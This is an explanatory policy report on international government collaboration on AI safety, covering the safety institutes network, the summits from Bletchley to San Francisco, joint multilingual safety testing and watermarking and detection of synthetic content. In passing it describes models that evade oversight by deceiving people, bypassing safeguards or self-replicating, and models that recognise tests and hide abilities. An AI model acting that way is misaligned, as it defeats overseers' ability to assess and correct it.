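# Priority areas for international governmental collaboration on AI safety

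## What joint government work on AI safety is, and what makes an area a priority

International governmental collaboration on AI safety is the work states do together to find out how advanced AI systems can cause harm and to prevent it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first state institutes for this work in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The Network started with three areas: synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI makes or alters; the testing of foundation models; and risk assessment of advanced systems. By late 2026 the list also included cyber capabilities, incident reporting, ways to check that parties keep an agreement, and loss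 of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

### Models, evaluations and institutes

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same class of models general-purpose AI. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. People usually use a model as part of a system, which adds instructions, safeguards and often tools such as a web browser. A model that looks safe alone may behave differently inside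 a system.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get out of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get answers that the developer meant to block. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. The results are used in a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a system are. Assessors can infer little about risk from a high score on a test of hacking skill, for instance, unless they also consider who will have access to the system and what safeguards are in place.

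An AI safety institute is a state body that runs such tests and studies the risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI in particular and no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office is the main exception among the Network's founders. It has a safety unit that works much like an institute, but the Office can also investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act and ask companies to correct them, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

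An institute without legal powers cannot order a company to hand over a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers decide who gets access and in what form. A tester who can only send in text and read the reply cannot carry out many of the more rigorous checks. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*, being part of a government gives the institutes better access to leading models and more leverage over reluctant companies. But the arrangement remains voluntary, and many of the evaluators whom the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* draws on thought that current tests suit companies better than they suit regulators or the public. Makers of medicines, by contrast, have to meet a regulator's standard of evidence. Cooperation between institutes does not remove this weakness, because a joint request for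 access still depends on the company's consent.

### Forms of joint work, from lightest to heaviest

Joint government work on AI safety can range from sharing research findings to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The forms differ mainly in how much a government has to give up. In the least demanding, it gives up some information and staff time. In more demanding forms, it has to rely on another state's judgement, and in the most demanding, it accepts limits on what it may do itself.

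The lightest form of joint work is exchanging findings. For example, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives a common account of the evidence but makes no policy recommendations and binds nobody. Sharing methods goes a step further, because the institutes agree on how to test but still run their own tests. The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. In a joint test, institutes examine the same model and compare results. In November 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

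A common standard sets out a method in a document that states and companies can hold one another to. The best examples come from older fields. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites cryptography, where countries worked together on international standards while each kept its own secure implementation. Incident alerts, in which one government warns others that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so, depend more on speed than on agreement about every detail. Public health offers a model. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during an emergency. AI has little comparable so far. The World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable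 arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's assessment in place of its own. For example, Canada might accept Singapore's test of a model without repeating it. *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site just before the Network's first meeting, listed this among the main potential benefits because it would save institutes effort and spare developers a series of nearly identical tests. Two years later, the World Internet Conference still recommended only that states "gradually explore" it.

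Verified limits are the most demanding form of joint work. States agree to ban or limit an activity, and each can check that the others comply. The precedents come from arms control. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them move towards agreements. States can also limit what a check reveals, as they do under the Open Skies Treaty. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

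Some writers expect lighter forms of cooperation to lead to heavier ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the agreement between the British and American AI safety institutes to share information, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. It argues that such work can help prepare for shared safeguards and monitoring under an international agency. This is plausible because people who have tested a model together know what a good test looks like. But the move to heavier forms is far from automatic, since states can compare results for years and still decline to rely on them.

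### Four tests for a priority

Most of the reasons given for or against states working together on a given risk come down to four tests. An area deserves joint effort if the harm crosses borders, pooled work achieves more than separate work, the partners need not share anything too sensitive, and the science is mature enough to agree on. The tests come from different sources, and the grouping is this report's own.

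The reason governments give most readily for working together on AI safety is that the risks cross borders. The Bletchley Declaration, which states signed at the first AI summit in 2023, called many of these risks "inherently international in nature", and both *Safer together* and Bucknall and colleagues build on the point. A harm can cross borders in two ways. Its effects may spread, as when an attack on one country's network brings down services in another. Or the product itself may spread. People in a hundred countries use the same model, and a prompt that defeats its safeguards in one of them will probably work in the rest. Nearly every fault in a widely used model crosses borders in this second way, so this test rules out little, and the choice of priorities depends mostly on the other three.

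Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the gain from pooling resources with projects that no single state could easily carry out alone, such as the International Space Station. *Safer together* also argues for specialisation: one institute could concentrate on incident response and another on technical evaluations, so that they compete less for scarce experts. Both sources also give reasons for caution. The fusion reactor ITER, also a pooled project, is nine years behind schedule. An institute that leaves an important subject to a partner is exposed if the two governments fall out. Contributing to a joint test also does not give an institute control over it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the Network's exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

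An area can be sensitive because of commercial secrets as well as military ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists from several regions, suggests looking for safety work that gives nobody much of a competitive edge. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety information while competing for customers. Bucknall and colleagues list what a government may fear when it works with a partner it does not trust: the joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the partner catch up, expose secrets, or give the partner an opening for sabotage.

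Readiness is the criterion that governments are most tempted to skip. The same model can appear safe or unsafe depending on the benchmark and test conditions, and a standard written too early would entrench that inconsistency. In February 2026 the Network's members announced that they agreed on principles concerning the reproducibility, transparency and objectives of evaluations. They left open how to test whole systems rather than models, and what information evaluators should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). NIST (2026), the American standards agency, called the result a "preliminary consensus". Evaluation is also getting harder in some ways. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

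Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better science leaves people exposed. It therefore seems sensible to use the readiness test mainly to choose the form of joint work, rather than to decide whether to work together at all. Common standards and mutual recognition need more mature methods, but institutes can exchange findings and test together before then, and this work is how the methods improve.

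### A simple case: safety tests in many languages

Developers have tended to build and check safeguards in English first. In 2025, institutes from eight members of the Network and the UK institute tested how well the safeguards of two models hold up in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the exercise. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on five kinds of harm, including privacy violations, violent crime and attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, and produced over 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran the prompts through both models, a third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

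The harm crosses borders because companies release the same model worldwide. Answers in the other languages were slightly less safe overall than those in English, though for both models they stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The gap also matters to English-speaking countries, because users there can make harmful requests in other languages.

Pooling also helped because no institute had staff fluent in all ten languages. Each institute checked between one and three. Machine translation could not replace fluent staff. A prompt that keeps its English names, or refers to a celebrity unknown in the country, no longer tests what it should, and the institutes concluded that literal translation was not enough.

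Very little of the material was sensitive. Anyone can download the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the prompts came mostly from published collections on subjects such as tax evasion and plagiarism. The institutes put the translated prompt sets online but did not say which model produced which results, a small sign that state bodies are careful not to appear to rank companies.

The case on readiness is mixed. The institutes had usable benchmarks and a workable procedure, but the judging model missed subtle harms often enough that people still had to check it, and most results rested on a single run and a handful of annotators. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the Network's next joint test, in which the institutes used two judging models instead of one to evaluate AI agents (systems that take many steps with tools and little human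 direction). Adan and colleagues note that the automated judges were still least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This level of readiness is enough for joint testing and for working out shared methods, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that one country must accept another's results.

### Grave risks and sensitive sharing

Translation is an easy case partly because the stakes are modest. The gravest risks tend to pass the first two tests easily but fail on sensitivity. To judge whether a model could help someone attack a country's power supply, testers may need to know how that supply is protected, and no government wants to explain this to a rival. Tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons run into the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues add two less obvious difficulties. Testers need elicitation, the craft of getting a model to show its full ability, and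 a partner who learns it can use it to make its own models stronger. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a good measure of it to see how close they are. Tests for false or biased content carry few of these dangers. If states cooperate wherever it is easiest, they will therefore work together mostly on the least serious risks.

How much this constraint limits cooperation depends on the partner. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and cyber abilities, subjects that neither would readily work on with a rival. It also depends on what is shared. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The risk was extremely grave, but the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about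 the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues think the most likely counterparts for AI are verification methods and shared protocols.

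## 2023 to November 2024: from a shared list of risks to three priorities

Governments first agreed on a common list of AI risks at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The list was long and unranked. Over the following year, a smaller group of governments turned parts of it into a programme of work, first at a summit in Seoul and then at a technical meeting in San Francisco, where they chose three priorities: synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment.

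### The list from Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The countries included China and the United States, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

For AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, the signatories listed familiar concerns such as bias, fairness, privacy and human rights. They treated frontier models separately. People might misuse these models on purpose, or the models might not do what people intend, which the signatories called "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which they thought frontier systems could amplify. They also noted, in a single sentence,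 that AI can manipulate content or generate deceptive content.

The countries promised modest joint work. They would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would write its own policies and collaborate with the others "as appropriate". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but created no body to run it.

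According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the delegates thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing", but differed on which risks should come first. Some suggested that AI's wider effects on democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent. The delegates left the boldest proposals for later summits. These included requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, having governments test models early in training, and turning voluntary commitments into law.

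On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in a smaller session without China. They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. They also planned to exchange staff and work towards shared test methods. The Network's joint testing grew out of this session, and most of its members took part in it.

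### Seoul: severe risks and a plan for a network

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) contains the two texts that shaped the later priorities. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on one of them, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. These countries included India, as well as Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley. China, Brazil and Ireland had attended Bletchley but did not join the statement.

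The ministers described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They were concerned about models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They were also concerned about models able or prone to evade human oversight, for instance by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission. They did not mention cyberattacks in their statement, although these had been a special concern at Bletchley six months earlier. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

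The other text was the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, signed by the same ten countries and the EU that had met separately at Bletchley. It was mainly about how they could work together, for example by sharing information about models, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and exchanging evaluations or building them jointly. The signatories also said they aimed to develop "an international network among key partners".

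The signatories did not decide what the network should work on, but intended to define priorities together later. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms for the institutes. Even so, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* judged the creation of safety institutes the most concrete outcome of the summits to that point.

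### San Francisco: four ways of working and three subjects

Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, had announced on the first day in Seoul that she would bring the institutes together near San Francisco. In September 2024 she and Secretary of State Antony Blinken named the ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was new to the group. Germany and Italy, which had both signed the Statement of Intent, now took part only through the EU. In their announcement, the two secretaries gave no reason for the change (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024).

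Some members had no formal safety institute yet and sent another government-backed office. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* reports that the British institute had £100 million in funding, secured until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/25. The American institute nevertheless became the first chair.

The meeting took place on 20 and 21 November. The members adopted a mission statement, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four lines of work:

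- Research: study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with other scientists, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: build common best practices, which may include joint tests and sharing the results of national ones.
- Guidance: develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion: share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

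These four are ways of working, and the first three match what Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, had described to CSIS as its core functions. The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so none of them promised the others any particular result.

The meeting's agenda had three subjects, and an institute could apply all four lines of work to any of them. On synthetic content, for example, it might study how easily people can remove a watermark, test a detection tool, advise companies on labelling, and give the tool to a country that has none. Testing appears in both lists because the institutes do it and its methods also need improvement. The organisers called both the four lines of work and the three subjects "priorities", which added to the confusion.

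The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes what the members wanted from each subject. For synthetic content, they wanted ways to show that material came from AI and safeguards against illegal output, such as child sexual abuse material. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. For foundation models, the members wanted a common understanding of how to run evaluations, so that their tests could eventually complement one another, and they had a small pilot test to discuss. For risk assessment, they endorsed a joint statement on what a good assessment requires.

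Australia and Canada led on the synthetic content agenda, according to the Australian Government's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot test, and the EU AI Office coordinated the risk statement with the United Kingdom.

### Why these three?

The organisers' fullest public account of the three priorities is a fact sheet from NIST (2024), *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, which describes them as "high-priority topics that stand to urgently benefit from international coordination". The organisers did not explain how they chose these topics or what else they considered. Their papers give reasons for working on each topic, but not for putting it ahead of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

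The reasons are clearest for testing. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the American institute had complained in May of a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and of underdeveloped test methods. Most of these institutes also existed primarily to do testing. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that the Network choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' technical skills, and benefits from collaboration. Evaluations fit all three criteria well. Institutes could help one another solve methodological problems, and companies would find it easier to deal with evaluators in several countries if those evaluators used similar methods.

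Risk assessment was also a plausible priority, because the Seoul ministers had promised to work out when a risk becomes severe, and that requires some agreement on how to assess risks. The organisers justified it more generally, saying that advanced systems pose new problems for assessors and that dealing with these was central to the Network's mission.

The choice of synthetic content is harder to explain. The US AI Safety Institute set out its reasons a month before the meeting in *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* (2024). AI-generated material was already doing harm through child sexual abuse images, fraud and impersonation, and it could erode public trust in information. Watermarks were not robust enough, and systems for authenticating content had security gaps. These are good reasons for research, but most of them would apply to a single country working alone.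 The only explicitly international point was how the spread of authentication tools might affect the flow of information in different countries.

There are signs that synthetic content was chosen because work on it was already well under way. The American institute published its finished guidance on the subject on the first day of the San Francisco meeting. NIST reported that the institute had also made watermarking and content authentication one of three topics in its technical dialogue with the EU AI Office. In September, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had held a session with outside experts to help the Americans prepare. According to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants wanted governments to standardise information about where visual content comes from, particularly in political advertising.

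Another clue is a list of AI topics that NIST considered "urgently needed and ready for standardization", which Adan and colleagues reproduce. It includes measurement methods, transparency about the origins of digital content, and risk-based management of AI systems. These correspond closely to the three San Francisco subjects, which suggests that the American hosts drew on work they already had under way. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the list also includes training data and incident response, which did not become subjects for the Network.

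The sensitivity of some risks probably also helped keep them off the Network's agenda. On the day the Network met, the United States announced a taskforce of its departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency, to test AI models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. Adan and colleagues had recommended a similar division of work before the meeting. They thought methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence, while the full Network worked on other aspects of evaluation. None of the organisers' papers gives sensitivity as the reason for the omission, but it is consistent with what they did.

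### What changed after Bletchley

The table compares the subjects that governments named at each of the three meetings.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | San Francisco, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Special concern | No mention | No topic of its own |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Special concern about biotechnology | Severe risk | No topic of its own |
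| Loss of human control | Substantial risk | Severe risk | No topic of its own |
| Bias and unfairness | Issue to address | No specific mention | No topic of its own |
| Deceptive or synthetic content | Brief mention, plus concern about disinformation | No specific mention | Priority topic |
| Testing | Tools for safety testing | Shared data sets and guidelines | Priority topic |
| Risk assessment | National policies based on risk | Plan for thresholds | Priority topic |
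| Monitoring of incidents | No mention | Possible joint step | No topic of its own |

The gravest dangers were no longer listed separately, although the members may still have been concerned about them. Two of the three new priorities, testing foundation models and assessing risks, are methods that can be used to investigate any danger, including a model's hacking skill or its potential to escape human control. Whether the Network would use them for this depended on what its members chose to test, and their pilot covered general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.

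Of the three priorities, only synthetic content concerned a specific kind of harm. Delegates at Bletchley had worried about false narratives and election interference, but the organisers in San Francisco gave child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images, fraud and impersonation as examples. Governments with very different views on free speech can agree that these are harmful, which may have made synthetic content easier to adopt as a shared priority.

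Incident monitoring is a more surprising omission. The Seoul signatories had listed it as a possible step, and participants at the Princeton session called for a worldwide system for reporting harm from AI. Adan and colleagues suggested it as the subject of a permanent working group. Monitoring would have given the institutes evidence about harm in actual use, which pre-release tests cannot supply. The organisers recorded no reason for leaving it out.

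### The objections

China's absence drew the most detailed discussion before the meeting. Adan and colleagues pointed out that China was close to the frontier of AI development and had shown it was willing to discuss safety. Several Chinese organisations were already doing work similar to that of the institutes. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had built a widely used platform for evaluating models. But the United States had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and existing members might be less open with a rival present. As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggested that China could become an associate member with limited access, or that individual Chinese scientists and research centres could attend as observers.

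The organisers invited scientists from governments outside the Network to the San Francisco meeting, but membership was less open. Raimondo had spoken of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners", which suggests that she wanted members who already trusted one another. Such trust matters for tests of cyber or biological capability, but much less for work on watermarks or languages. The group was therefore suited to sensitive work, but most of the subjects its members gave it were not sensitive.

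India is a different case, since it had supported both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It had not signed the Statement of Intent and had no established institute, but the same was true of Kenya, which became a member, so neither could have been decisive. The membership announcements contain no explanation for India's absence.

People also disagreed about whether the Network was focusing on the right dangers. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reported that Raimondo opened the meeting by warning of "the possibility of human extinction". Loss of control nevertheless had no track of its own. A month before the meeting, the Center, an American advocacy group, had complained in *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that safety was becoming a smaller part of the summits.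 It had been the only subject at Bletchley and one of three in Seoul, and would be one of five in Paris. The Center wanted the institutes to press their leaders to reverse the trend.

Participants at the Princeton session, by contrast, accepted that security risks could be far-reaching but wanted the institutes to deal with harm from current systems too, such as bias in language models or failures of AI in the water supply. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) likewise called for discussions across many disciplines to complement the technical network.

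The joint statement on risk assessment partly addresses both camps' concerns. The members agreed that assessments should be comprehensive, which in principle covers bias as well as loss of control. But a general promise does little about loss of control when nobody yet knows how to measure it. Adan and colleagues noted that existing methods could not adequately assess whether AI systems might act autonomously in unexpected ways. The lack of good tests made a shared standard premature, but it was also a strong argument for joint research, so the Network could have given loss of control a research track.

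The remaining objection was that the Network's agreements would not be binding. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the meeting that testing had to become mandatory, because otherwise there was "nothing to really verify or ensure" that companies were following their own safety plans. The Network could not require testing, and Adan and colleagues observed that it had no secretariat and no means of promoting compliance. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, added that the Network had no mandate to set global standards and should advise the organisations that did.

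Raimondo defended the voluntary approach on commercial grounds. "Safety is good for innovation", she said, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). She argued that safety creates trust, which leads more people to use AI and so to more innovation. CSIS made a similar case by comparing the institutes with the American road safety agency, which awards cars up to five stars after crash tests. Most manufacturers take part willingly because a good score helps them sell cars. But the comparison is less encouraging than it looks because the agency can also set binding safety standards and order recalls, and most of the institutes lacked such legal powers.

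Voluntary work can still feed into binding rules elsewhere. CSIS noted that the EU AI Office had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models, and might use the Network's work if it was mature enough. Members could also agree on how to measure a risk while each setting its own limit, much as countries can use the same crash test but require different scores.

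All of this depended on the members staying committed, and the commitment of the chair, the United States, was already in doubt. Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting, had vowed to repeal the executive order that set the agenda for the American institute's work.

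## Synthetic content: the research agenda of 2024 and the labelling rules that followed

Governments began working together on synthetic content to address four main harms: fraud and impersonation, sexual images of children, intimate images of adults who have not consented, and the deception of voters. The European Union, China and India now legally require companies to mark AI-generated material. An EU ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

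Sexual images account for the largest figures. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake applications hundreds of millions of times. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, helped users generate millions of explicit images of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Ahn's *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (2026) counts illegal items from South Korea's 2025 presidential race, but the count does not show how many voters they misled. Fraud is harder to count because a victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

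A label helps only where the harm comes from deception. A voter who learns that a candidate's speech is synthetic may discount it, but a fake nude picture harms the woman it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. So for sexual images, governments need ways to stop people from making and spreading the material, and marking can at most help investigators.

### Provenance data, watermarks and detectors

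Provenance data is a record of a file's origin, stored in the file itself. When a generator produces an image, it records in the file that the image is synthetic, and often when and with which tool it was made. It then computes a short code from the image and the record and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone has since altered the image or the record, the check fails. The best-known specification of this kind is C2PA.

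The method is precise, but its records are easily lost. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and text pasted into a message cannot carry one, so a missing record proves nothing. A forger can also sign a fake and claim that it came from a camera, so viewers have to know which signers to trust. The Network's research agenda, which the Australian Government published in July 2025, raises two further problems. Several people may edit a file in turn with different software, and a detailed record may reveal more about the file's creator than they would like.

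A watermark is a pattern in the content that is too faint for people to notice. In an image, it may consist of tiny changes in brightness that follow a secret key. In text, the pattern can be in the choice of words, because a language model usually has several plausible next words. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the model chooses words from one half more often. A detector that has the key counts the words from the favoured half and compares the total with the number expected by chance.

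A short text contains too few word choices to carry a reliable mark. An unmarked passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 140, the excess is more than five standard deviations, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million unmarked passages. Among unmarked messages of 20 words, about one in 17 would reach the same share of favoured words (14 of 20) by chance.

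The same arithmetic explains why text watermarks do not survive translation. The translator picks new words without the key, so the count falls back to the level expected by chance. Image watermarks last longer, but even the strongest can be attacked, and a forger may copy a mark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. People who run a downloadable model themselves may be able to switch off the marking. Still, some researchers quoted in the Network's agenda consider watermarks reliable against less sophisticated adversaries, and most people who share a fake are probably not trying to defeat its watermark.

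The third technique is to train a detector, which needs no mark in the content. The detector learns from many genuine and synthetic examples to recognise statistical traces, such as regularities in wording or odd features in an image, and then estimates the probability that a new item is synthetic. The Australian Government lists the usual complaints that these detectors are inaccurate, work after the fact, and give probabilities that ordinary users find hard to interpret. Early research suggests that detectors are more likely to flag English essays as synthetic when the writers are second-language learners. Most work on synthetic text has covered only English and a few other languages with plenty of data.

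### Why rare fakes produce false alarms

When fakes are rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag more genuine items than fakes. If 100 of 10,000 items are fake, a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine items would flag 95 fakes and 198 genuine items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
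| All items | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 32 per cent. If half the items were fake, about 98 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For nine in ten alarms to be correct when 1 per cent of items are fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine item in a thousand.

A platform that deleted everything this detector flagged would remove two genuine items for every fake. The detector would be useful as a first filter for human checkers, who would look at 293 items instead of 10,000 and miss only five fakes. A government that wants to rely on another's detector test therefore needs to know both error rates and how common fakes are where it plans to use the tool. A well-designed watermark largely avoids these false alarms because its owner can set a very strict threshold, but it can only identify content that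 somebody marked.

### The Network's research agenda

The organisers of the San Francisco meeting presented an outline of the agenda in November 2024. Eight months later, all ten members except the United States, the Network's first chair, supported the final text. The agenda lists 15 possible topics under four questions. It is not binding and does not rank the topics by importance.

The first question was how to test and improve safeguards inside models. The members wanted more independent research on preventing non-consensual intimate images, because companies do most of this work. One method, concept erasing, retrains a model so that it can no longer produce sexual images, without degrading its other output. The members also asked whether safeguards still work after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Even small, apparently harmless adjustments can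 weaken the safeguards. The remaining topic was models that handle several media at once, where a harmless picture and a harmless sentence may together produce something harmful.

The second question was how to evaluate marking and detection techniques. The members proposed mapping the competing standards, which include C2PA, an open specification called SEAL, a blockchain-based system and a standard for digital fingerprints. Weaknesses often appear only where content passes from one system to another. The members also wanted benchmarks for removing, altering and forging watermarks, and more realistic tests in general, because researchers often test detectors on data that look little like what people post.

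The third question concerns society. Researchers know very little about how synthetic content affects public trust or how people interpret labels. The members worried that marking might deepen existing inequalities, especially outside the Global North. They also asked what happens when people use authentication to vouch for real content. A genuine photograph without a record could then look suspicious, and it isn't clear how much AI editing makes a real picture synthetic.

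The last question covers newer techniques, including:

- text watermarks that survive translation;
- better tests for detectors that work without marks, with fewer false alarms;
- detection that also considers who posted an item and how it spread;
- ways for fact-checkers and journalists to work with detection tools;
- stronger algorithms underneath all of these.

The agenda describes the open questions sensibly, but it is weaker as a plan for joint work because it assigns no topics to members and sets no dates. A benchmark for forged watermarks would help every regulator that has to judge a marking system, while the effect of synthetic content on public trust could take social scientists decades to study. Because the agenda gives both topics equal priority, each government is left to fund the research it would have funded anyway.

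### What became of the $11 million

The table sets out the six pledges that NIST listed in November 2024.

| Funder | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | One financial year |
| South Korea | $7.2 million | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million | Each year |
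| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Focus on safeguards |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | For 2025 |

The headline figure of "more than $11 million" is correct only if it includes a single year of the Korean money. With all four years, the total is nearly $17 million. However, USAID designated its share for safe and responsible AI in partner countries, and research on synthetic content was only one part of that.

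The Trump administration soon marked about 5,800 USAID awards for termination, according to Devex's *Nearly 10,000 awards cut from USAID, State Department*, and it is unclear whether any of the $3.8 million American contribution reached researchers. The administration also cancelled scores of university grants for research on misinformation and other harmful content online. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that one of them, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was for a tool to detect fabricated videos and photos. That grant was separate from the Network's pledges but was for the kind of work they were meant to encourage.

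South Korea's work is more visible. The first director of its AI safety institute said at the launch that the government had already allocated a budget for deepfake countermeasures in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The institute now takes part in a working group on deepfake research with the National Forensic Service and the internet companies Kakao and Naver, which Digital Today says will meet every six months. Korean and Singaporean researchers are also building a deepfake detection platform together in a project that runs until August 2028, according to VentureSquare, a Korean business site. It is not clear how much of this the pledged $7.2 million paid for, and the Korea–Singapore project came from the science ministry's programme for international research rather than from the Network.

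### Europe's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as synthetic. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

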